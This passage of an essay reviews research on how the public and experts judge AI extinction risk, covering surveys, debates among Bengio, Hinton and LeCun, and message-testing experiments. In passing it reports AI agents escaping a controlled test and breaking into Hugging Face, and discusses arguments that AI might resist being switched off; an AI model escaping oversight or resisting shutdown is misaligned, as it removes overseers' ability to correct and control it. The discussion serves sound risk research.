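Even a successful replication would have supported Trippenbach and colleagues' claim only indirectly, because Many Labs 4 tested whether thoughts of death make people more patriotic, not whether they make people dismiss a warning. Terror management theory explains dismissal separately. It holds that while people are consciously thinking about death, they push the thought away or tell themselves that they are not in danger. This seems plausible, but it cannot explain why people treat AI differently from other threats. Nuclear war would kill them just as surely, yet more than half of the Americans YouGov asked named it as a likely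 cause of human extinction.

### Not looking, and looking selectively

People also avoid information for reasons that have nothing to do with death. In one much-repeated experiment, a participant chooses between $6 and $5 for herself. Taking the $6 may leave a stranger with $1 instead of $5, or it may do the stranger no harm. She can find out which by clicking a button, at no cost. In 2023, Linh Vu and colleagues pooled experiments of this kind, with 6,531 participants in total, and found that 40% chose not to know. The share of generous choices was about 16 percentage points lower when people could remain ignorant than when the experimenters told them the consequences.

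Someone who suspects that reading about AI risk would oblige her to change jobs or give up a tool she likes has a similar reason not to read about it. The parallel is loose for most people, because their choices have almost no effect on whether anyone builds superhuman AI. They may avoid the subject because it is unpleasant and they can do nothing about it, which is not obviously irrational. Avoidance also cannot explain the reaction of someone like Marta, who has read and accepted the warnings.

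Other people look at the evidence but judge it by whether they like its conclusion. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. In 2019 Peter Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants and found that people judged the same information more favourably when it suited their political side. The effect had an average correlation of about 0.25 and was nearly the same size for liberals and conservatives.

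This may not be due to motive alone. A person who already has good grounds for a belief can reasonably be suspicious of a study that contradicts it, whatever she wants to be true. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues avoided this problem in a 1995 experiment by randomly assigning people to act for the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit, so that earlier beliefs could not explain a difference between the sides. Participants read the same case file and predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. The two sides' predictions differed by about $19,000 when participants knew their role before reading the file, and by about $7,000 when they learned it only afterwards.

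A similar experiment could test for motivated reasoning about AI. Researchers could give a random half of the participants shares in an AI company, have everyone read the same arguments about the risk, and ask how likely a catastrophe is. Until someone does this, motivated reasoning is a plausible explanation for some people's doubts, and equally for some people's belief. A campaigner who has given years to the cause has reasons to want the danger to be real, and Wennerberg suspects that some doomsayers find the apocalypse a little thrilling. The motive to doubt should be strongest among people whose income and reputation depend on AI, and some leading AI scientists say they have felt it.

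## How experts come to doubt or accept the risk

Weber thinks climate scientists worry more than most people about climate change partly because their training leads them to rely on analysis. But experts also have intuitions, formed over years of work on particular problems, so expertise may just change the experience that intuition draws on. If so, experts from different fields could study the same danger and still disagree enormously about it.

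That happened in an early survey on climate change. *Expert opinion on climate change* (Nordhaus, 1994) reported interviews with 19 experts about how much warming would cost the world economy. Nordhaus, an economist who later won a Nobel prize, was one of the 19. According to *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021), a critique of his methods, the group consisted of ten economists, four other social scientists, and five natural scientists and engineers. The table shows their central estimates of the loss in yearly output.

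| Warming | Lowest | Median | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C by 2090 | 0% | 1.9% | 3.6% | 21% |
| 6°C by 2175 | 0% | 4.7% | 6.1% | 35% |
| 6°C by 2090 | 0.8% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 62% |

Nordhaus reported that the natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times higher than those of mainstream economists. One climate scientist refused to give a number and marvelled that economists would give one based only on a rise in average temperature.

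Climate scientists gave a disaster more weight than economists did. In *Climate Risk Communication*, Dutt and Gonzalez attribute this to how each group had learned about the climate, an idea they credit to Nordhaus. On this view, the difference is an example of the description-experience gap, because the scientists knew about future warming from models that describe it, while the economists relied on their own experience of the climate.

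Little direct evidence supports this explanation. Dutt and Gonzalez ran an experiment in which 87 people chose between paying a $6 carbon tax now and risking a larger one in 10 or 60 years. People who learned the odds by sampling responded more strongly to the likelihood of the larger tax than people who read the odds. This result fits the earlier research on description and experience, but it doesn't show why economists and climate scientists disagreed in 1994.

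In 1991 the economist William Nordhaus divided the American economy into sectors by how much they depended on the climate. He put about 3% of output in highly sensitive sectors, such as farming and forestry, and 87% in sectors that warming would hardly affect, such as manufacturing and finance. On that view, if farms and forests lost half their output, the total would fall by only about 1.5%. A biologist might object that the other sectors depend on farming because their workers need food. According to the 2021 critique, fires and floods also damage factories, and nobody can work in a factory if heat has made the area uninhabitable. The two sides seem to have started from different assumptions about what an economy needs, so an economist could have read every climate model and still kept his.

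Economists have since become more worried. In a 2015 survey by the Institute for Policy Integrity, economists who had published on climate change expected 3°C of warming by 2090 to cost about 10% of output, compared with an average of 3.6% in Nordhaus's survey. *Gauging economic consensus on climate change*, a later survey with 738 respondents, found that economists were more alarmed than five years before. Some of the rise since 1994 may reflect who answered, because eight of Nordhaus's ten economists worked mainly outside environmental economics. The rest could come from better evidence or from living through hotter summers, but we can't tell from the surveys how much each contributed.

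### Bengio, Hinton and LeCun

Experts in the same field can reach different conclusions about the risk. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. In 2023 Bengio and Hinton began to warn publicly that AI could destroy humanity, while LeCun, who had seen the same systems, remained unconvinced.

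Bengio attributes his delay in accepting the risk mainly to not wanting to believe it. In an August 2023 blog post about how AI researchers confront catastrophic risks, he wrote that the idea is hard to accept because it makes researchers question their role and the value of their work. He has since said in interviews that he had known about the arguments for years but ignored them because he wanted to feel good about his research. He says ChatGPT and the thought that his young grandson might not have a future changed his mind.

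Bengio's wish to think well of his work can explain why he was slow to accept the risk, but not why he changed his mind, since he had as much reason to think well of it in 2023 as before. ChatGPT gave him new evidence, because it could do things he had expected to take much longer. His grandson may have made him feel a danger he already half believed in, though this added no evidence about AI.

People are often wrong about why they once believed something, and a person who has changed his mind may be too quick to blame his old opinion on weakness. Bengio's story is unflattering to him, which is some reason to believe it. But it is evidence about one man, and other scientists may doubt the risk for different reasons.

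Hinton had long thought of artificial neural networks as poor imitations of brains, but in May 2023 he told *MIT Technology Review* that he had suddenly changed his mind about whether they would become more intelligent than people. One reason was that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, knew far more than any one person, even though the large language models of the time had at most a trillion connections and a brain has about 100 trillion. Hinton thought this might mean that the models had a better way of learning. His other reason was that identical copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it almost instantly by exchanging the numbers that store what they have learned, while people cannot copy their knowledge into someone else's head.

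GPT-4 had also read far more than anyone could in a lifetime, so it may have known more without learning better. The point about copying does not have this weakness. But both reasons concern how capable AI could become, not whether it would harm anyone. To argue that it would, Hinton relies on the claim that a system with almost any goal has a reason to seek control.

Timing also played a part in his case. He told *The New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. He revised that estimate when he learned something new.

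LeCun has also given detailed reasons for doubting that language models can reach human-level intelligence. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, he compared a model's training data with a child's. A large model had trained on roughly 10 trillion words and word fragments, or about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in around 20 megabytes a second through the eyes, for a total of more than 10¹⁵ bytes, at least 50 times as much as the model. He concluded that text leaves out most of what a child learns about how the world works.

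He also thinks that intelligence does not make something want to dominate others. He argues that humans have that urge because they evolved as a social species, and that engineers need not build it into a machine.

His remaining reasons concern what would happen if some AI did behave badly. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets them out from the same interview. He argued that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody keeps a decisive lead for long, and that new technologies have always led people to develop countermeasures. He also said that an AI that tries to manipulate people will have to get past their own AI assistants, which will be at least as smart and will block it as a filter blocks spam.

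LeCun's point about language models looks weaker than it did in 2024, because systems built around them have since learned to complete much longer tasks. But many of these systems also learn from images and trial and error, so their success does not show that text alone is enough. His point about domination does not address the argument that a system might resist being switched off simply because it could not finish its task once off. He replies that engineers can build in limits on what a system may do. That would solve the problem, but engineers do not know how to make the limits hold. Countermeasures help only if people survive the first serious failure.

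LeCun has interests too. He worked for Meta until late 2025, when he left to start a company that pursues an alternative to language models, so he stands to gain if he is right about them. That is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

New evidence about the models cannot fully explain why these scientists disagree, because all three had access to it. Hinton was struck by how much knowledge the models stored in so few connections, and LeCun by how little they understood after training on so much text.

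### What other experts estimate

People in the field often call someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from 0% for LeCun, through about 50% for Hinton, to almost 100% for Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These figures are less precise than they look. Hinton has said that he would personally put the risk above 50%, but gives 10 to 20% because other people he takes seriously are less worried. His figure therefore depends on whether one wants his own impression or his judgement after considering other people's views.

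Most experts fall between these extremes. In the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

People chosen for their forecasting skill give lower figures than AI specialists do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The specialists knew more about AI, but people who already feared it may have been more likely to become specialists in its risks. The superforecasters had proved their skill mostly on questions that resolve within a year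 or two, which is weak evidence that they can judge events decades away.

### Do sceptical experts know the arguments?

An expert may know how to build AI and still have read little about its dangers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 111 (about 10%) responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that Field also belonged to.

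He found that respondents tended to fall into two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that could escape control. Of the whole sample, 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, according to 77%, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. At least 20% must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because a person can take a danger seriously and still think others exaggerate it.

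Field also asked how well respondents knew various concepts. The first four in the table come from AI safety, and the last two from ordinary machine learning.

| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |
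| Markov random fields | 41% |

Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any aim gives a system reason to protect itself and gather resources, and it is a central step in the argument for the risk. Only 21% of the experts Field surveyed said they knew the concept well or fairly well. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had *heard* of it, but this is a mistake, because his figures include people who had only heard of it in a separate 63%.

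Some respondents may also have known the idea but not its name, since 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. The last two rows show that people often do not recognise technical terms even from their own field.

Respondents who knew more of the safety concepts tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research.

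His data only weakly support this. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The ten or so safety researchers alone could produce most of that correlation, because they know the terms from their work and were much less likely to call the risks overstated. If they rated their familiarity two points higher than everyone else on the five-point scale, the correlation would be nearly −0.2 even with no link between familiarity and opinion within either group. People who worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers, so their worry may explain their familiarity.

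An experiment within the survey better tests whether information changes minds. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of three warnings about technology or a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions changed little, and he found no significant differences between the texts. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, around 22 per text, so he could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading one short passage is also a poor substitute for knowing the research.

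Some respondents doubted the risk for reasons that do not seem to come from ignorance. One complained that the reading extrapolated naively from a graph, and another wrote that neural networks could never produce AGI. They may be wrong, but changing their minds would take evidence about AI, not just learning the vocabulary of AI safety.

### Eight weeks of argument

If sceptics mainly lack information, long discussions with people who have it should narrow the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to narrow it this way in April and May 2023. The "concerned" side consisted of 11 specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. The sceptical side had nine superforecasters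 and two specialists.

For eight weeks the sceptics and the concerned participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and according to the Forecasting Research Institute, three of them did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

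Both the sceptics and the concerned group expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed over what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being, compared with 40% for the concerned group. So the sceptics accepted much of the danger but, after considering it, forecast that most of it lay centuries away.

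The two groups started their forecasts from different assumptions, both drawn from the past. The sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from the extinctions that followed the arrival of a more intelligent species. For example, many large mammals died out as humans spread across the continents.

The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more. One reader of the results suggested that the group had to rely on such arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

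When people start this far apart, ordinary evidence will not bring them together quickly. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more likely to appear if AI were going to cause a catastrophe than if it were not. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

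The sceptics generally wanted to see dangerous behaviour before they believed the theory. The public also responds more to experience than to warnings, but a careful forecaster would ask for the same evidence. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face provided some of it, since AI agents got out of a controlled test. The break-in did not show that the agents could keep running if people made a determined effort to switch them off.

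For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. This could reflect conformity, but the Forecasting Research Institute thinks it more likely that participants would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of important new information.

The study had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so it can't show how experts in general would respond to a long debate. But the sceptics' low estimates are hard to attribute to indifference or to a failure to hear the arguments. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

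### Where public arguments part ways

Koçak and colleagues looked for the sources of disagreement in the opinions about AI that guests expressed on Fridman's podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. For each opinion, language models listed the premises that led to the conclusion and labelled each one as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal claim or a value judgement. Two models did each task separately, and a third combined their answers.

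This produced 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The team compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, looking for premises that contradicted each other. The table covers "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled the others. The last column shows the share each type would have if it caused disagreement in proportion to how often it appeared in the arguments.

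| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40% | 29% |
| Forecast | 26% | 11% |
| Fact | 19% | 39% |
| Value judgement | 11% | 17% |

Speakers mostly disagreed about what AI would do next and what would cause it. They disagreed about facts only half as often as expected, and seldom about values. LeCun, for example, agrees with Yampolskiy that extinction would be unacceptable, but he expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and he thinks a large number of good AI systems would keep the bad ones in check. Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence forever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine, because extremely complex software would have to run without a single bug for a century or more, and people would get no second chance after a fatal mistake.

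Two human reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructed arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them, so the models seem to have represented the speakers fairly. However, across all the topics, about three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise that the models had to infer. Podcast guests are also not a random sample of experts.

The method could not have detected a motive like Bengio's. Before 2023 he would presumably have given technical reasons for not worrying, and a transcript would have contained those reasons but not his wish to feel good about his work. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that what speakers say may differ from their private reasons for their opinions.

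It is also unclear where the speakers' causal beliefs come from. Nobody has observed a superhuman AI, so experts have to reason from something they know better. LeCun draws on the history of technology, in which people have usually found ways to counter new dangers, while Yampolskiy draws on software, in which nobody has managed to remove every bug. Each knows his precedent far better than most people do, but he cannot tell from it whether superhuman AI will be similar.

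## What happens when the risk is made to feel closer

Experts such as LeCun and Yampolskiy judge superhuman AI by comparing it with something they know well. Most people have no such comparison, so a headline, a talk or a story might influence them more. Researchers and campaigners have tried all three. If people dismiss the risk because it seems remote, making it feel closer should change how they respond.

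### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants saw five headlines about existential risk, with short introductions. Others saw five about present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

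Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. These ratings are judgements about the world, so they are closer to credence than to felt risk, although Hoes and Gilardi often describe the results as "concern".

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants also rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so a participant could raise her rating because the headlines made AI sound more powerful, even if she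 thought catastrophe no more likely than before.

Even after reading about extinction, people rated present harms as more likely. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. The impact ratings make such comparisons between harm to oneself and harm to humanity hard to interpret, though, because participants gave existential catastrophes about the same impact as present harms. Few people can really think that biased software would be as bad as the end of humanity. The scale may explain the similar ratings, since someone who gives job losses an 8 out of 10 can give extinction only two points more.

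### The finite pool of worry

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. This could happen if people have a "finite pool of worry", as Agar and Vilaça assumed, so that worrying more about one danger leaves less worry for others.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction headlines distract people from AI's present harms, and found no consistent sign that they do. In the first experiment, participants who had read those headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction (p = 0.051). In the third and largest, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The third result has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so it is consistent with a fall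 of up to about 0.2 points but not with one of 0.42. Extinction headlines may therefore slightly reduce concern about present harms, but probably not by much.

This is only indirect evidence against a finite pool of worry. Someone could spend less time worrying about deepfakes and still rate them just as harmful. Five headlines may also cause too little worry to displace other worries. A more direct test would make people seriously worried about superhuman AI and ask them a week later how often they had worried about other dangers.

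Institutions may have tighter limits on their attention than individuals. A newspaper has one front page, and a committee that spends a day on superintelligence cannot spend that day on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that extinction warnings don't distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open how the warnings affect political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

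*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes instead that claims that existential risk distracts from present harms are largely unsupported. Attention to present harms had not fallen as people talked more about existential risk, and in some cases it had grown. But both could have grown because AI itself became a bigger subject, so the trend cannot rule out that present harms would have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

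### Arguments, articles and videos

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* tested whole arguments rather than headlines. In 2024, the group surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds. The survey measured belief directly by asking participants, before and after they read one of eleven arguments, to estimate the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or leave it largely powerless.

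In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate was 24%, and the average change was an increase of about 1.3%, presumably percentage points.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling, and only two others did worse at raising estimates of the risk. At least some people seem to have responded to being given an argument, regardless of its content.

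In an earlier round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, often while calling the argument fairly compelling, and only seven raised them. In the main round, the argument from expert opinion did worst, perhaps because it gave 5% as an example of what experts believe. The median participant's estimate was 11%, so trusting the experts would have meant lowering it.

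AI Impacts calls the survey "small and scrappy" and did not check it carefully for errors. Still, the decoy provides a comparison, which several more encouraging studies lack.

*The effectiveness of AI existential risk communication* describes a study, with no control group, in which American and Dutch participants answered the same questions before and after seeing news articles or videos about extinction from AI. *AI x risk in the news* reports a similar test, in which median concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a 0 to 10 scale after an item from The Economist. That shift is much larger than the other experiments found, and it concerns something closer to felt risk. But people who have just read an alarming article can easily guess what answer a researcher hopes for when she repeats the question, and without a control group nobody can tell how much of the rise comes from that.

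Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot in which people read about catastrophic risks for about three minutes. Afterwards, 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation and 79% said they were more concerned, though only 21% said they were *much* more concerned. Participants were reporting changes in their own views, so someone who had always been worried might have ticked "more concerned" just to express that worry.

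### An evening at Harvard

A longer, more personal encounter might have more effect than three minutes of reading. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

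About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

This change is smaller than it sounds, because participants chose from seven ranges and the 50% and 70% are midpoints. The middle person's answer moved up by one option, from "40–60%" to "60–80%". The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants gave the same answer as before. Estimates changed most among people who said they had known little about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had known nothing.

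| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, so the fall in the last row may be due to chance. The overall pattern is plausible, since arguments should have the most effect on people who have not heard them before. It also fits the debate between superforecasters and concerned specialists, in which weeks of argument barely changed the minds of people who had already formed a view.

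But Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People whose minds the talk had changed may have underestimated how much they had known before it, which would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and everyone else.

The audience was also far from typical. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% of them agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher answered 5%, although that version did not tell people to assume unimpeded development. Forty people completed the first survey but could not be matched with a second, and they may have been the least impressed.

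Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they could not separate the effect of the arguments from that of spending an hour in a room full of worried people. An audience that heard an equally skilled sceptic would have made a good comparison. Soares also had an interest in the result because he was studying his own talk. He and Kestin report most of these weaknesses themselves.

Participants became more confident in their estimates, and the share who *strongly* agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. This shows that they thought the issue was important, but since nobody asked them to rank it against other issues, it doesn't show that the risk had become more salient. Changing how likely people think the risk is may have little effect on its salience, as Jain's poll of voters suggested.

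### Choosing between messages

Campaigners often care more about what people do than what they believe. Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

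Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, although they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method can only rank messages. Existential risk could have come last whether all 18 messages would have moved people to act or none would have. Trippenbach and colleagues had no group that saw no message, and they recorded what people thought would move them, not whether anyone signed anything. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could shift its average. In the mental-health theme, a short first-person account of a chatbot that seemed a good therapist until the user began to doubt what was real did so badly that it pulled the average down. A vivid personal story does not always help.

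Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success, though such weapons could also kill enormous numbers of people. That makes it less likely that respondents rejected existential risk simply because it was too terrible to contemplate. They may have found a weapon easier to believe in than an AI that escapes control.

Two of the four people who wrote the paper work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say they want to mobilise the public, which explains why they measured willingness to act rather than belief, though it does not make their ranking wrong. If a father signed a petition about chatbots and children but still thought extinction from AI was absurd, the message would still count as a success.

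Trippenbach and colleagues still hope such a petition would help, because independent audits and safety tests before release could guard against catastrophes as well as present harms. They admit that a campaign could achieve only age limits on chatbots. Their focus groups also raise doubts about the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

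Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports different findings on how to talk about catastrophe. Engagious, a message-testing firm, held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

In the first round, Engagious used a script that gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a plain account of how OpenAI's agents escaped their test and broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they no longer dismissed the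 future dangers as scaremongering.

If that is right, real events persuade people better than famous names do, which would fit how poorly the expert-opinion argument did in AI Impacts' survey. It would also help explain why general polls moved so little over the summer, since people who had not heard about the break-in could not react to it. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that faster progress and the summer's incidents may have raised awareness, but says its evidence on how quickly awareness changed is uncertain.

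The focus groups are weak evidence, however. Engagious gives no sample sizes or scores, and the second round had different participants and a script that differed in other ways. For example, this script included an acknowledgement that AI risk sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *Star Trek*. Either the acknowledgement or the incident could have made the danger easier to accept.

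In the first round, Engagious also found that participants supported six proposed policies, including a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. So people may support rules meant to control superhuman AI without feeling that it is close, or even thinking it likely.

### Writing oneself into the story

In *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues tested a more personal way of making a danger feel close. A participant tells a computer system about her life, and it writes the opening of a story in which something goes wrong for her. She continues the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever she pauses, a language model suggests the next few words, which she can accept or ignore.

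The two experiments concerned science funding and satellite security, not AI risk. In the first, which had 1,007 American participants, one group wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to the grants that train doctors and researchers. In the second, which had 894 participants, one group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. Each experiment also had two comparison groups. One read a story or scenario written by experts, and the other used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

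The table shows how much higher the scores of the main group were, in standard deviations.

| Topic | Measure | Compared with reading an expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Felt closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding | Policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security | Felt closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security | Policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

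If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 or 0.38 standard deviations means there is about a 60% chance that a random participant who wrote her own story would feel closer to the issue than a random participant who read the expert's story. On attitudes, the figure would be about 65% for satellite security but only 55% for science funding.

The effect on closeness is the less surprising of the two. One of the questions was whether participants could clearly imagine how cuts to science funding would affect them personally, and they had just spent six minutes imagining that. The comparison with the expert's story is also flawed in the first experiment. The expert's story described a success of science, in which a new treatment had cured a girl's cancer, while the participants' own stories described a loss, so the two differed in more than their main character.

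These results do little to support construal-level theory. Its failed replications tested whether distance makes people think more abstractly, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues gave people a concrete story and asked how close it felt.

Closeness rose by almost the same amount in both experiments, but attitudes changed much more in the one about satellites than in the one about science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites. Among participants who knew little about science funding, attitudes moved by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, but they hardly moved among the rest.

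It is unclear which topic superhuman AI would resemble. AI is constantly in the news, which suggests that a story would change few minds. But many people who have firm views on chatbots and jobs may never have thought much about losing control of AI.

Some participants also found their own stories hard to believe. Implausibility was the most common complaint about the satellite stories, and one person called hers "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The 14-month wait for a doctor ranked second among both the things people praised and the things they criticised. It gave them something definite to picture or reject. This problem would probably be worse in a story about superhuman AI, because almost any detail about how the AI takes over would be a guess.

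A few participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy. Similarly, a person writing about AI might movingly describe losing her job to a machine without considering whether anyone could switch the machine off.

### Informing people or merely persuading them

People can learn something true from a vivid story. Several participants in the satellite experiment realised for the first time that their card payments and phones depended on satellites. This gave them a good reason to want better protection for satellites, since an attack would do more damage than they had thought. But writing the story gave them no evidence that an attack was likely.

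The same limit would apply to Marta, the nurse who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and feels very little. Suppose she writes about a night shift on which the hospital's AI systems stop obeying the staff. She might notice how much of her work depends on software and begin to feel some of the alarm she thinks a 20% chance deserves. But if she also raised her estimate to 40%, she would have mistaken a vivid picture for evidence, as readers of *AI 2027* can. A colleague who had looked into the risk and put it at one in a thousand could be just as frightened by the story, and her fright would be out of proportion.

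If a technique works equally well on people who are right to be calm and people who are wrong to be, its success doesn't show which group someone is in. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their system to make an invented danger feel personal. They consider this less of a threat than ordinary propaganda because participants write the story themselves and can reject suggestions, but whoever runs the system still chooses the scenario.

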